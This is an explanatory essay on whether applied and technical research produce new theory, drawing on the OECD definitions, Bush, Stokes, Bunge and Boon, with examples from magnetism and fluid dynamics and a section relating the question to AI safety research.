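# Whether applied research produces new theory, in engineering and in AI safety

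## Fundamental, applied and technical research

Research is systematic work that adds to what people know. Governments, universities and companies commonly sort it by purpose. Fundamental research, or basic research, aims to understand something, with no particular use in mind. Applied research seeks new knowledge to reach a practical goal. Technical science, also called engineering science or technological science, is the systematic study of human-made things and how to design them and make them work.

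People have long disagreed about what applied and technical research contribute to theory. A theory here means a connected set of general statements that explains or predicts a class of cases. A single measurement, the design of one bridge and a rule of thumb for beam thickness are not theories, even if the rule never fails. Some people hold that applied research takes its theory from fundamental research and puts it to use. Others hold that trying to use a theory tends to expose what it leaves out, and that people then have to produce new theory to finish the work.

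The study of metals includes all three kinds of research. A physicist does fundamental research when she asks why copper bends but glass shatters, and traces the answer to defects that slide through copper's crystal structure. A team does applied research when it searches for an alloy that would let a turbine blade run hotter. The team needs knowledge that nobody has yet, but it chooses what to study according to what would improve the blade. An engineer does technical research when he studies how welded joints crack under repeated loading and works out a general method for designing joints that last. His work is also applied research, because he has a practical goal. The two categories can overlap because "applied" refers to the aim of the research and "technical" to its subject matter.

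### The OECD definitions

Statisticians who measure spending on research and development mostly follow the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the current edition of a guide more than fifty years old. (The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is an association of mostly wealthy countries.) It distinguishes three types of activity:

- Basic research is experimental or theoretical work that people do mainly to learn what underlies the things they observe, "without any particular application or use in view".
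- Applied research also seeks new knowledge through original work, but chiefly for the sake of a specific, practical aim.
- Experimental development is systematic work that draws on research and practical experience, produces additional knowledge, and aims at new products or processes or at better versions of existing ones.

One of the OECD's examples is from the chemistry of polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics. Studying a class of polymer-forming reactions under various conditions is basic research. Trying to optimise one of those reactions to produce a polymer with given mechanical properties is applied research. Scaling up the laboratory process and evaluating production methods and possible products is experimental development.

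All three types of research have to produce new knowledge. The OECD counts an activity as research and development only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. People who accept these definitions can therefore disagree only about whether the new knowledge from applied research includes theory, which the definitions leave open.

Experimental development, in the OECD's usage, is a type of activity, so the term is not a synonym for engineering or technical science. The OECD classifies fields of knowledge in a separate scheme, which lists engineering and technology alongside the natural sciences, medicine, agriculture, the social sciences and the humanities. A materials engineer can therefore do basic research, and a historian can do experimental development. The OECD's own example of the latter is a museum exhibit that historians design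 from earlier findings and that serves as a prototype for other museums. Experimental development also has an end point, unlike a science. When a car maker tests whether a technology will work in a new model, the testing is experimental development for as long as the outcome is uncertain and the work meets the other criteria. After that, the remaining work on the car is ordinary product development, while the scientific study of how such components behave continues.

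*What is technological science?* (2007) concludes that the technological sciences are neither branches nor applications of natural science. According to the paper, they have at least six defining characteristics. They study human-made objects, include the practice of design, and define their objects by function. They evaluate those objects by standards specific to their category, such as what makes a good bridge. They also idealise less than the natural sciences do, and accept a close enough approximation where an exact mathematical solution is unnecessary.

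Some of these characteristics are weak on their own. Poser (1998), in *On Structural Differences between Science and Engineering*, points out that physicists also make many of the things they study, such as isotopes and light of a single wavelength. *Science, Technology, and the Science-Technology Relationship* (2019) similarly objects that design cannot mark the border either, because experimenters design and build apparatus all the time. The 2007 argument survives these objections only because it rests on all six characteristics together.

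### Aim, result and institution

There are at least three ways to decide which kind of research a project belongs to, and they can disagree.

Fundamental and applied research are usually distinguished by their aims. The OECD sorts projects by the expected use of their results, and suggests asking how soon someone could apply them and how wide the range of applications might be. Poser gives a case where little except the aim differs. An engineer who wants to build a fusion reactor and a physicist who studies plasma (the hot, electrically charged gas inside one) may both need to know whether a certain high-energy state is possible. The physicist wants an answer that holds for the whole universe, while the engineer wants cheap energy. The weakness of this criterion is that the researcher, the employer and the funder may each have a different aim for the same project. Stated aims are also poor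 evidence. *Science, Technology, and the Science-Technology Relationship* notes that scientists now routinely have to justify grant applications by their possible technological and social benefits, whatever their private motives.

A second way to distinguish fundamental from applied research is by the form of the result, regardless of motive. On Poser's account, natural science seeks universal truths, while engineering seeks rules for turning one type of situation into another. Such a rule can work or fail, but it is neither true nor false. By this criterion, a project to repair a machine counts as fundamental research if it ends with a general explanation of why such machines fail, even if nobody intended it to.

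Research can also be classified by the institution that does it. Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who ran the United States' wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, in effect used this criterion in his report to the President, *Science The Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945). He put research spending by industry and government at $140 million in 1930 and $309 million in 1940, and called it "almost entirely applied research". Spending by colleges and universities, which he treated as the main home of basic research, rose from $20 million to $31 million. He admitted that the figures involved arbitrary definitions. Classifying research by institution makes accounting easier but misclassifies some work. For example, researchers at the electronics company Philips did not always aim at immediate applications between 1947 and 1972.

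Irving Langmuir's work for the American manufacturer General Electric shows how differently the criteria can classify the same research. According to the political scientist Donald Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, Langmuir became fascinated by the surfaces of the electronic components that the company made. His research was applied by institution, and it laid the basis for patents that secured General Electric's market position for years. It was fundamental by result, because he worked out the physics of those surfaces, an advance in physical chemistry that earned him a Nobel Prize. Whether it was fundamental or applied by aim depends on whether one considers Langmuir's fascination or a manufacturer's ordinary reasons for paying a scientist.

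### The linear model and Pasteur's quadrant

Bush wrote his report in reply to a letter of November 1944, in which President Roosevelt asked, among other things, how the government could aid research in peacetime. The report also explained in general terms how science leads to technology. "Basic research is performed without thought of practical ends", Bush wrote, and it yields general knowledge of nature and its laws. In his account, this knowledge helps with many practical problems but may not completely solve any one of them, and applied research supplies the complete answers. Bush called basic research "scientific capital", the fund from which practical applications must draw, and the pacemaker of technological progress.

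Later readers turned this account into the linear model, in which basic research comes first, applied research takes up its findings, development turns them into products or processes, and production follows. In this model, theory passes only from basic to applied research. Applied researchers may be highly inventive, but they don't produce the general statements they work with.

Bush's own account was more qualified than the model. He allowed for "notable exceptions" among industrial laboratories and observed that many of the most important discoveries came from experiments with very different purposes. Stokes adds that Bush defined basic research by its search for general laws, and that later readers turned his remark about practical ends into a definition. According to Stokes, the simpler version spread because scientists wanted federal funding to continue after the war without federal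 control over what they studied, and a theory in which useful technology comes from undirected research supported their case. According to the letter of transmittal in the White House's *A New Golden Age* (2026), Bush's report shaped American science and technology strategy for decades.

Stokes set out his alternative in December 1994 at *Science The Endless Frontier 1945-1995*, a Columbia University conference on Bush's legacy. His main example is Louis Pasteur, the French founder of microbiology. Pasteur wanted to understand disease and fermentation at the most fundamental level, and also to deal with anthrax in sheep and cattle, cholera in chickens, rabies in people, and the spoilage of milk, wine and vinegar. Stokes says that Pasteur, in his mature period, "never did a study that was not applied", and that he laid out a new branch of science in the course of those studies.

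Pasteur makes trouble for anyone who pictures research as a line from basic to applied. The middle of the line is the wrong place for him, because he was not half-hearted about either goal. He belongs at both ends, and one point cannot be in two places. Stokes's remedy was to treat the two goals as separate dimensions, so that a project can score high or low on each:

| | No use in view | Use in view |
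|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Pure basic research (Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| Does not seek it | Not empty, but Stokes gave it no name | Pure applied research (Edison) |

Niels Bohr represents the first cell because he had no immediate use in mind when he worked out his model of the atom. Thomas Edison represents pure applied research. As an example, Stokes describes how Edison noticed an odd electrical effect while heating a filament in a vacuum, recorded it in his notebook and went back to work on commercial lighting. If he had asked what the effect meant, he might have shared in the discovery of the electron.

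The linear model is also sometimes wrong about the order of events. Stokes points to science that explains phenomena found only in technology. Nobody had seen surfaces like those Langmuir studied until manufacturers made the components, so the physics of those surfaces could hardly have come first. Stokes preferred to think of scientific understanding and technical know-how as two loosely coupled paths that often advance independently but at times change each other's course. The OECD now takes a similar position. It warns that the order of its three types of R&D does not imply a sequence and that experimental development can inform basic research.

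Stokes's examples are good evidence that one person can pursue understanding and use together, but not of how common this is, since he picked them to make a point and was arguing for a new agreement between scientists and government. His scheme also doesn't fit neatly with the OECD's official one. The OECD recognises "oriented basic research", which people carry out expecting it to help with some broad class of problems, but a study of rabies that aims at a treatment has a more specific goal. Under the OECD's wording, someone would have to decide which of Pasteur's aims was primary, while Stokes claims that the two were inseparable.

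### Separate questions inside the dispute

People who argue about whether applied research produces theory are often arguing about different questions. One is whether it ever does. A single case would settle that if the research had a practical aim and its result was a theory that went beyond the theory available at the time. The last condition matters because an engineer who derives a new formula from accepted physics may only have done a difficult calculation.

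Famous cases cannot show how often applied research produces theory, because the projects that produced none do not become famous. In *The Production of Knowledge in Applied Sociology*, Fernández Esquinas proposes that applied sociology mostly yields descriptions and empirical generalisations, and much less often tested theories. He attributes this to clients, who need results by a deadline, have little interest in how a finding fits with earlier ones, and want to hear about things they can change. A city government that commissions a study of crime can change the number of police on the street but can do little about social inequality, so the study will concentrate on policing even if inequality explains more of the crime. This is plausible, but he argues from working conditions rather than a count of studies, and his conclusion may not apply to fields such as metallurgy. He also argues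 that applied projects can help produce theory, because they have most of the money in sociology and can pay for the large, long studies that a theory needs.

Whether work still counts as applied once it has produced a theory depends on the definition of "applied", which can settle the whole argument unnoticed. If the word refers to a project's aim, Pasteur's work on rabies stays applied whatever came of it. But if it refers to a kind of result, any project that yields a theory stops being applied, and "applied research never produces theory" becomes true by definition. Stokes's own label has a little of this effect, since it classes Pasteur's studies as basic research. The aim is the safer criterion for testing the claim, and the philosopher Mario Bunge also used it in arguing that technology is applied science.

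### Why the question arises for AI safety

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing it through many simple units. Adjustable numbers set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training sets these numbers, typically by measuring how far the network's outputs on example data are from the desired ones, changing the numbers slightly to reduce the gap, and repeating this many times. Generalisation is success on cases that were not among the examples. Machine learning theory is the mathematical study of what learning systems can learn, how much data they need, and why they generalise.

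AI safety is research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Alignment is the part of this research concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend.

AI safety has a practical aim by definition, so most of it is applied research if research is classified by its aim. It is also close to technical science, because it studies human-made systems. But nobody writes the numbers inside a trained network by hand, and the people who train a network often cannot tell from those numbers what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. Assurance about that requires a general account of how such systems behave, which machine learning theory may not provide. Langmuir was in a similar position, because the surfaces he studied also did not exist until engineers made them.

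If the linear model describes the field correctly, safety researchers should expect to take their theory from machine learning, and to wait where machine learning has no theory they can use. If Stokes's model is closer, they may have to produce some of the theory themselves, and other people who study learning systems could then use it. Researchers already disagree about whether AI safety is a kind of engineering, a part of machine learning or a science with its own theory. Which model is right also matters to funders who want safer systems, because they have to choose between paying for general theory first and paying for work on safety problems in the expectation that it will produce some theory.

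## Bunge's view that technology is applied science

Mario Bunge was an Argentine physicist turned philosopher who taught at McGill University. In *Technology as Applied Science*, Bunge (1966) asked what kind of knowledge technologists have, how their rules relate to scientific laws, and whether success in practice can show that a theory is true. He thought most philosophers had neglected these problems, probably because they mistook technologies for crafts and assumed that crafts contain no theory.

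Bunge wrote of applying both scientific theories and the scientific method to practical goals. A researcher who has no theory to apply can still apply the method, and may end up with a new theory. But Bunge's title has come to represent a cruder view than the one he held. *A Neglected Topic* cites his paper as the "classic" source for the idea that technology is mainly applied natural science, which suggests that technology is not a separate field of knowledge. That idea also dominated science policy in the decades after the Second World War, and it is close to the linear model that readers drew from Bush's report.

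### Technology and craft

Craftsmen and technologists both have rules for getting things done. A smith may know that a magnet stops attracting nails once it has been in the fire long enough. His rule is reliable, and he needs no physics to follow it. According to Bunge (1999), in *Ethics and Praxiology as Technologies*, a technological rule differs from such a rule of thumb because it rests on a scientific law. (Praxiology is the general theory of action.)

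This doesn't depend on which rule works better, since a good smith may get better results than a bad engineer. The law matters when somebody meets a new case. A smith who has only worked with iron has to start experimenting again when someone hands him a nickel magnet. An engineer who knows that each magnetic metal loses its magnetism at its own temperature can look up the figure for nickel, roughly 355 °C.

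Bunge thought that practical people need a separate stock of technological knowledge, made up of theories, rules that rest on laws, and data. People get this knowledge by applying the method of science to practical problems. He did not think that practical people need to know most of science, because much of it is too remote from anything they do.

### Substantive and operative theories

Bunge divided technological theories into two types. Substantive theories are about the things people act on, and operative theories are about the action itself. In his examples, a theory of flight is substantive because it is about aircraft, while a theory of how best to distribute aircraft over a territory is operative because it is about the decisions of the people who run them.

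According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, Bunge regarded substantive theories as largely applications of scientific ones. A theory of flight, for instance, applies fluid dynamics, the physics of moving liquids and gases, to wings. Operative theories instead originate in applied research, with no scientific theory preceding them. They depend on science only for their method: the people who build them idealise, use abstract concepts, and correct the theory when its predictions or its inferences about past events disagree with the data.

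Suppose an airline wants to know how many spare aircraft to keep at each airport. Its planners might treat breakdowns as random events with a known average rate, calculate how much each extra aircraft reduces the expected delay, compare their predictions with last year's records, and revise their assumptions where the predictions were wrong. If the result holds for any fleet with such breakdowns, they have a general theory. They would have developed it without using any aerodynamics, and no physicist could have supplied it for them.

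Bunge accepted that a whole class of theories begins in applied work, so the phrase "merely applied science" misstates his view. He had doubts only about substantive theories, which are about the things acted on, and even there his word "largely" leaves room for exceptions. To refute him, one would need a substantive theory that came out of applied research and was not already implicit in existing science. A new theory of scheduling, however original, would only confirm what he said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that his substantive theories correspond to theoretical tools and quantitative data, two of the six kinds of design knowledge that the aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti later listed.

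In 1999 Bunge listed computer science and artificial intelligence as "epistemic" technologies, alongside physical, chemical, biological and social ones. He would call a theory of how people should supervise an AI system operative, and a theory of what happens inside a trained neural network substantive. If his 1966 account is right, AI safety researchers should be able to develop their own theories of supervision but mostly have to borrow their theories of networks.

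### From a law to two rules

Magnetism gives a simple example of how a law becomes a rule. In iron, each atom behaves like a tiny magnet, and neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Heat disturbs the alignment. Above about 770 °C, which physicists call iron's Curie temperature, the alignment breaks down and the iron stops being a magnet. The steps from this law to a rule are:

- Law: iron above its Curie temperature is not a permanent magnet.
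- Statement about action: if someone heats a magnetised piece of iron above its Curie temperature, it loses its magnetism.
- Rules: to demagnetise a piece of iron, heat it above its Curie temperature. To keep it magnetised, do not.

The law holds for iron anywhere, even where nobody will ever go. The statement about action, which Bunge called nomopragmatic (from the Greek words for law and action), involves a person doing something but is still true or false. Kornwachs's *A Formal Theory of Technology?* gives its general form as "A produces B". Only the rules mention a goal. They are instructions, which on Bunge's view can be effective or ineffective but not true or false. Poser's account of engineering rules has the same feature.

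Bunge generalised the pairing in 1999. He wrote that any law with a possible practical application is the basis for two rules, one for attaining a goal and one for avoiding an effect. His example was a supposed sociological law that the crime rate is a linear function of the unemployment rate. The first rule that follows is that a government that wants less crime should create jobs. The second is that anyone who wants more crime should disregard unemployment. Bunge thought the second rule had real users, including the companies that build and manage jails.

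The crime example shows why the middle step matters. Two quantities can rise and fall together because a third factor moves both. If a collapse in local industry raised unemployment and separately broke up the families and clubs that had kept young men out of trouble, the linear relation could hold perfectly, yet a job programme might leave crime unchanged. A rule therefore needs a law about what causes what. There is little doubt about the cause in the magnet example, since anyone with a furnace can heat the iron and observe the result.

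The two rules in a pair also differ in strength. Heating iron above 770 °C is enough to demagnetise it, so anyone who follows the rule for demagnetising will succeed. Staying below 770 °C is necessary for keeping iron magnetised but not enough, because hammering or an opposing magnetic field can also demagnetise it.

### Why practical success does not prove a theory

Bunge rejected the idea that, if rules rest on laws, every working machine is evidence for the theory behind it. He listed the "alleged validating power of action" among the problems his paper dealt with, and argued that practical success usually does not depend on the whole theory being true.

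A false theory can work in practice if the user relies only on a part of it that is true. Navigators can find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. The sphere does not exist, but the angles are correct. Practical work can also succeed despite errors that would refute a theory in a laboratory. A lens maker can do most of the job by assuming that light travels in straight rays, although light is a wave, because the difference is too small to matter for most lenses. Engineers also add safety margins, so a bridge may stand even if they miscalculated its loads by a third. In most practical situations, many things also change at once. A patient who recovers after a treatment may have recovered because of the treatment, the rest, or the natural course of the illness.

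Failure is equally hard to interpret. A machine built on a true theory may break because a supplier sent bad steel.

One could object that experiments have the same logical weakness, since a false theory can also predict an experimental result correctly. Bunge conceded in a Spanish-language article that theories in pure and applied science had become so complicated, and observations so dependent on theory, that it was often hard to tell what a result confirmed or refuted. Practice and experiment therefore differ in degree. An experimenter can hold most conditions fixed, measure precisely and choose a case where rival theories disagree, whereas an engineer usually wants to stay well away from such cases.

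Kornwachs observes that in everyday engineering thinking, success does justify technological knowledge, and that research and development departments take less interest in its foundations. That is reasonable if "justify" means "give people a reason to keep using it". But success doesn't show that engineers know why something works, which they need to know when they want to use it under untested conditions. For example, a company that trains an AI system in a certain way and then sees fewer harmful answers has a reason to keep the method, but does not yet have a reason to believe its own explanation of the improvement.

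### How Bunge later separated technology from applied science

In 1966 Bunge used "technology" and "applied science" almost interchangeably, but he later stopped. His 1967 textbook describes theories in applied science as the basis for systems of rules, and in a later edition the same sentence refers to theories in technology.

Scarano (2020), in *The Inverse Approach to Technologies*, finds that Bunge characterised technology in four ways over his career: by its useful goals, by the rationality of its actions, by the statements about action that ground its rules, and finally by designs that draw on science. The last and most detailed characterisation, from 1985, defines technology as the field of knowledge concerned with designing artefacts and planning how to make, run, adjust, maintain and monitor them, in the light of scientific knowledge. Bunge counted formal organisations and high-yield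 grain as artefacts, and management and teaching as artificial processes.

The 1985 account gives technology its own method. The technologist recognises a practical problem, produces a design, builds a scale model and a prototype, tests it, evaluates the result, and revises the design or reformulates the problem. An applied scientist can stop once there is new knowledge, but a technologist still has to make something that works. Scarano adds that technologists often use words such as "feasibility", "tolerance" and "machinability", which applied scientists rarely use. Bunge admitted, however, that the border between applied science and technology was not always clear.

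In this account, planning is the reverse of forecasting. A forecaster uses the laws, a system's present state and the influences on it to work out its future state. A planner starts with the laws, the present state and a desired state, and works out which influences would bring the desired state about. The planner's problem is often harder, since there may be many ways to reach that state or none.

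Bunge also tried to list everything that makes up a family of technologies. Durbin (2006), in *In Search of Discourse Synthesis*, reproduces his eleven-item list. A body of knowledge is one item, and others include a professional community, the society around it, a set of problems, aims such as inventing new artefacts, and values such as the benefit of society. Bunge would have had no reason to make the list so long if he had believed that technology was just science put to use.

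Scarano attributes the view that technology is merely applied science to John Stuart Mill, who in the nineteenth century called technology "art". In Mill's procedure, the practical person chooses an end and hands it to the scientist. The scientist treats it as an effect, investigates its causes, and returns a theorem about the circumstances that would bring it about. The practical person checks whether those circumstances are within human power and, if they are, turns the theorem into a rule. Everything except choosing the end and checking the resources happens inside science. Mill's practical people never produce a theory, not even an operative one, so "merely applied science" describes his position far better than Bunge's.

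### What is and what is to be

The philosopher Henryk Skolimowski objected in the same 1966 issue of the journal *Technology and Culture*, arguing that science concerns what is, while technology concerns what is to be. Herbert Simon, who worked on economics, psychology and computing, wrote in almost the same words in his book *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) that scientists deal with how things are and engineers with how things ought to be. If this is right, it seems odd to call technology a kind of science, applied or otherwise, because no amount of knowledge about how things are settles how they ought to be.

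Bunge can accept the distinction. His rules already contain a goal, unlike laws, which is why he denied that rules are true or false. He adds that a person who wants to change something reliably has to know how it behaves. For example, an architect has different aims from a geologist but still needs to know whether the ground will hold.

The distinction is also less tidy than the slogan suggests, because engineers spend much of their time finding out what is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that designers often need to know how a material or component behaves in extremely specific circumstances, and that when the sciences lack this information, as they often do, the engineering sciences produce it. Skolimowski and Simon identified a real difference in aim, but that difference does not determine who produces theories.

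The objection does weaken Bunge's position on values. According to Durbin, the philosopher Friedrich Rapp, a friendly critic, complained that Bunge's precise description of technology left open which values to choose. Bunge replied that people have to know which values are at stake before they can oppose any of them, and that he favoured democratic ones. Durbin thinks the weakest point is Bunge's assumption that facts and values can be cleanly separated. Durbin may be right about a judgement such as "this bridge is safe", which combines a measurement with a decision about how much risk is acceptable. His criticism matters less for the origin of theories, since a decision about acceptable risk is not a theory.

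### Whether a rule follows from a law

Kornwachs raises a more technical objection, showing that one cannot in general deduce technological rules from laws, even if the rules rest on those laws.

Part of the reason is that laws and rules have different kinds of value. Logicians treat "if A, then B" as false only when A happens and B does not. In particular, they count it as true whenever A does not happen. Bunge did not evaluate rules that way. If nobody carries out the action, nobody has found out whether the rule works. For a single piece of magnetised iron the comparison looks like this:

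| Heated above 770 °C? | Demagnetised? | "If heated, then demagnetised" | "To demagnetise, heat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | Effective |
| Yes | No | False | Ineffective |
| No | Yes | True | Undetermined |
| No | No | True | Undetermined |

The last two columns do not match, so one cannot read off the effectiveness of a rule from the truth of the if-then statement.

Kornwachs then tries to repair the deduction with deontic logic, the logic of obligation. Suppose H stands for heating the iron above 770 °C, D for its being demagnetised, and O for "ought". The inference one would like to make, from "H produces D" and O(D) to O(H), is invalid. Someone who ought to demagnetise a watch has no obligation to heat it to 770 °C, and should not do so. But given Kornwachs's assumptions, one can validly infer O(not H) from "H produces D" and O(not D). If the iron must stay magnetised, nobody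 may heat it that far. One can also deduce O(H) from O(D) if heating is the only way to demagnetise the iron.

From this Kornwachs hypothesises that people can never use natural laws directly, but only to prevent states they do not want. On this view, a machine is a filter that blocks unwanted natural processes. The logic does not support so strong a claim. When heating is the only way to demagnetise something, the valid conclusion is an instruction to heat it, which is as direct an action as any. The formal result supports only the claim that a goal and a law together oblige a person to do what is necessary for the goal, but not to choose one sufficient means among several.

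The best defence of Bunge is that he never claimed rules could be deduced from laws. Kornwachs himself credits Bunge with the finding that they can't be, and says it still irritates engineers. A law grounds a rule by giving people a reason to expect the rule to work. They still have to want the result, be able to perform the action, and prefer it to the alternatives. Kornwachs concludes from these further conditions that natural science is not the core of technological knowledge. He may be right, but wants, abilities and preferences are not theories, so the fact that rules can't be deduced from laws is not by itself evidence that technologists produce theory.

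In 1993 the Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto restated the relation between law and rule without calling technology applied science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed that descriptive science consists of theories and explanations, and that its counterpart, design science, consists of technical norms of the form "if one wants to achieve X, one should do Y". He took the notion of a technical norm from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, and it corresponds closely to Bunge's technological rule.

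A technical norm is easy to confuse with an anankastic statement, which is a statement of natural necessity of the form "if X is to be achieved, Y needs to be ...". "If this iron is to stay magnetised, it needs to stay below 770 °C" is such a statement, and it is true. "If you want it to stay magnetised, you should keep it below 770 °C" is a technical norm, and on the encyclopedia's account it has no truth value. A norm has a matching true anankastic statement only when the action it recommends is necessary for the goal. "If you want to demagnetise it, you should heat it" may be sensible advice to someone with a furnace, but heating isn't necessary, because hammering the iron would also work. Niiniluoto's terms, like Kornwachs's logic, do not explain how the truth of the statement supports the norm, and von Wright wrote that he did not understand how the two were related.

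### Whether laws ever supply designs

Miller (2023), in *Putting Science to Work*, denies that theoretical science ever supplies technology with solutions. He thinks it only eliminates proposals that engineers would otherwise have to test laboriously in practice. He calls this a "mighty favour", but an indirect one, and holds that there is no routine procedure for applying laws to unsolved technological problems.

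He argues partly from cases where people managed without science. Cooks bake successfully without knowing chemistry. Opticians invented the telescope by experimenting with spectacle lenses, and most of its later improvements came from lens grinders and instrument makers rather than from theory. Bunge can reply that cookery and early lens grinding were crafts. This reply is not wholly satisfying, because if every useful invention not based on a scientific law counts as craft, then technology rests on scientific laws by definition, and no historical case could count against the claim.

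Miller's other cases involve people who knew the science but could not see its use. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had proposed the nuclear theory of the atom, reportedly dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", though Miller notes that one historian questions how sceptical he really was. In 1940 a group under the Nobel laureate George Thomson advised the British government that work on atomic energy was probably futile. The basic science of fuel cells is more than a century old, but it has not been enough to enable anyone to mass-produce an efficient cell. These cases are good evidence that knowing a theory is not enough to see its uses, but they do not show that the theory contributed nothing once somebody had thought of a use.

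The logical form of laws helps explain this history, because a law can be restated as a prohibition. For example, "All iron above 770 °C is unmagnetised" means the same as "there is no magnetised iron above 770 °C". An engineer who proposes a magnet for the inside of a furnace at 900 °C can learn from this law that iron will not work, but not which material would.

In the magnet case, though, the law nearly supplies a solution. It includes a condition, high temperature, that people know how to bring about, so the step to "heat it" is trivial. Einstein's equation E = mc², by contrast, relates mass to energy but specifies no action that would release the energy, and somebody had to discover the chain reaction separately. Miller's claim fits laws like Einstein's, which are probably the more interesting ones. Bunge's recipe for making two rules out of a law does work for laws like the magnet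 one, and he restricted it to laws with a possible practical application.

By 1985 Bunge's view was close to Miller's. According to Scarano, Bunge required a design to satisfy several conditions: it must not violate natural laws, someone must be able to make it with current means, it must work reliably, and its cost must stay within a limit. Ideally its benefits should also exceed its undesirable effects. The first condition excludes designs in just the way Miller describes. None of the conditions produces a design, which is presumably why Bunge treated design as a separate step.

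### Where substantive theories come from

The objections so far concern rules and designs, and Bunge can accommodate most of them. His account of substantive theories is more vulnerable. Cuevas-Badallo (2005), in *A Model-based Approach*, includes him among the philosophers who accepted that technologists can develop theoretical knowledge. But she objects that he still tended to treat this knowledge as a transformation of earlier natural science, and that the transformation was "never adequately explained".

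In the magnet example, the rule follows almost directly from the law, so there is little to explain. Getting from the general equations of fluid motion to a theory of flight takes many steps. Engineers have to decide which effects to ignore, find quantities they can measure, and run experiments to fill in what the equations leave open. "Application" is a fair name for these steps if they are all routine, but it obscures the production of new theory if some of them require new concepts or new general statements.

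Bunge's later philosophy makes his earlier account harder to maintain. In 1985, in a passage Scarano quotes, he wrote that every artificial thing has emergent properties "and possibly also emergent laws". An emergent property belongs to a whole but not to any of its parts, as stability belongs to an aircraft but not to a rivet or panel. The parts still obey the laws of nature. But if an artefact can have laws that no natural thing has, natural scientists will not have found those laws before the artefact existed, and a theory of them cannot simply be an application of earlier science. Someone has to study the artefact to find them, and the people trying to make it work often have the most reason to do so.

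## The argument that application produces new theory

Practical work could lead to theory in three ways besides the study of artefacts that have laws of their own. General laws may be too idealised to cover a particular device, which then needs a new model. A device may fail even though accepted theory implies that it should work. Designers may want to know the best performance any possible design could achieve, which they can't find out by testing the designs they have.

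### Laws too idealised for the device

Boon (2004), in *How Science is applied in Technology*, follows the philosopher Nancy Cartwright in arguing that basic laws are not strictly true of concrete things. Anyone who applies a law has to idealise, approximate and sometimes add something ad hoc, and the theory contains no rules for doing this. Boon draws partly on her own research as a chemical engineer to reject the older philosophical view of application as deduction, in which an engineer combines the law with the conditions inside the device and derives what will happen.

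One of her examples is the German engineer Ludwig Prandtl's account of how a liquid flows around a sphere. Nineteenth-century physicists had two sets of equations for moving fluids. The Euler equations leave out friction, and they imply that a body moving steadily through a fluid meets no resistance, which is false. The Navier–Stokes equations include friction, but nobody could solve them for most shapes of practical interest. In 1904 Prandtl proposed that friction matters only in a thin layer next to the surface, where the fluid slows from its full speed to a standstill.

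The thickness of this boundary layer on a smooth flat plate is roughly 5L/√Re. L is the length of the plate, and Re, the Reynolds number, is the speed times L divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity (a measure of its internal friction). For a wing treated as a plate one metre from front to back, moving through air at 50 metres per second, Re is about 3.3 million and the layer is about 3 millimetres thick.

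Boon divides this kind of work into stages. The picture of two regions is a causal model of what the liquid does. The mathematical model uses the Navier–Stokes equations inside the layer and the Euler equations outside it, and joins them using the conservation of mass and momentum. Experimenters then measure whether the liquid behaves as the model predicts. The equations came from existing physics, but the decision to divide the flow did not, and that decision let engineers use the equations for wings, ships' hulls and turbine blades.

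Most models cover much less. *Science, Technology, and the Science-Technology Relationship* cites Cartwright's study of laser physics, where physicists used at least six models of natural broadening, the slight spread in the frequency of the light that even an undisturbed atom emits. Each model suited a few types of experiment, and the physicists didn't see them as rivals. This is good evidence that physicists need more than general theory in the laboratory. But it also suggests that such work usually produces narrow models, which are hardly theories if they fit only two or three kinds of experiment.

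In the 1970s the Starnberg group, a group of German scholars, tried to work out when practical goals lead to theory proper. They thought that a natural science passes through three stages. Researchers first explore and classify, then work out a general theory of their field. Once that theory is mostly complete, outside goals can direct its further development, and researchers produce special theories for particular uses. The group called this last stage "finalisation". They insisted that the special theories are new knowledge, and complained that the term "applied science" wrongly implies that people are only using existing knowledge.

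In nuclear fusion research, for example, the practical goal determines which part of plasma physics theorists develop. A reactor needs a plasma that is hot enough and stays contained for long enough. Theorists turn this requirement into a condition within the theory, and consider only plasmas for which the product of temperature and containment time exceeds a minimum.

Some of the group's historical cases fit the scheme better than others. The fluid dynamics developed for aircraft built on a mature theory, classical hydrodynamics. Nineteenth-century agricultural chemistry, which contributed to artificial fertilisers, had no complete theory behind it, so the group had to speak of "relative theoretical maturity" instead. If agricultural chemists created new theory, as the group claimed, then a complete general theory helps applied research produce new theory but is not necessary.

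### Phenomena that exist only in artefacts

Boon defines the engineering sciences by their subject, the physical phenomena inside technological devices, such as the thermodynamic cycle in a heat engine. A theory of that cycle is general and explanatory, but it concerns something that people built, so it has no obvious place in a division of knowledge into laws of nature and practical know-how about machines. In *The relationship between science and technology*, the physicist Harvey Brooks similarly lists technology as a "fertile source of novel scientific questions".

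Giant magnetoresistance is a good example. In a stack of magnetic and non-magnetic metal layers, each only a few atoms thick, electrical resistance falls sharply when a magnetic field lines up the magnetisation of the magnetic layers. This happens because electrons have a property called spin, which can point either of two ways, and an electron passes more easily through a layer whose magnetisation matches its spin than through one that opposes it.

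Suppose a stack has two magnetic layers, and an electron meets a resistance of 1 unit in a matching layer and 5 in an opposing one. If the layers point the same way, half of the electrons meet a total resistance of 2 and the other half 10. The two groups carry current side by side, so the stack's resistance is 2 × 10 / (2 + 10), or about 1.7. If the layers point in opposite ways, every electron meets one matching layer and one opposing layer, a total of 6, and the stack's resistance is 3. Because its resistance depends on which way the layers point, the stack can sense weak magnetic fields.

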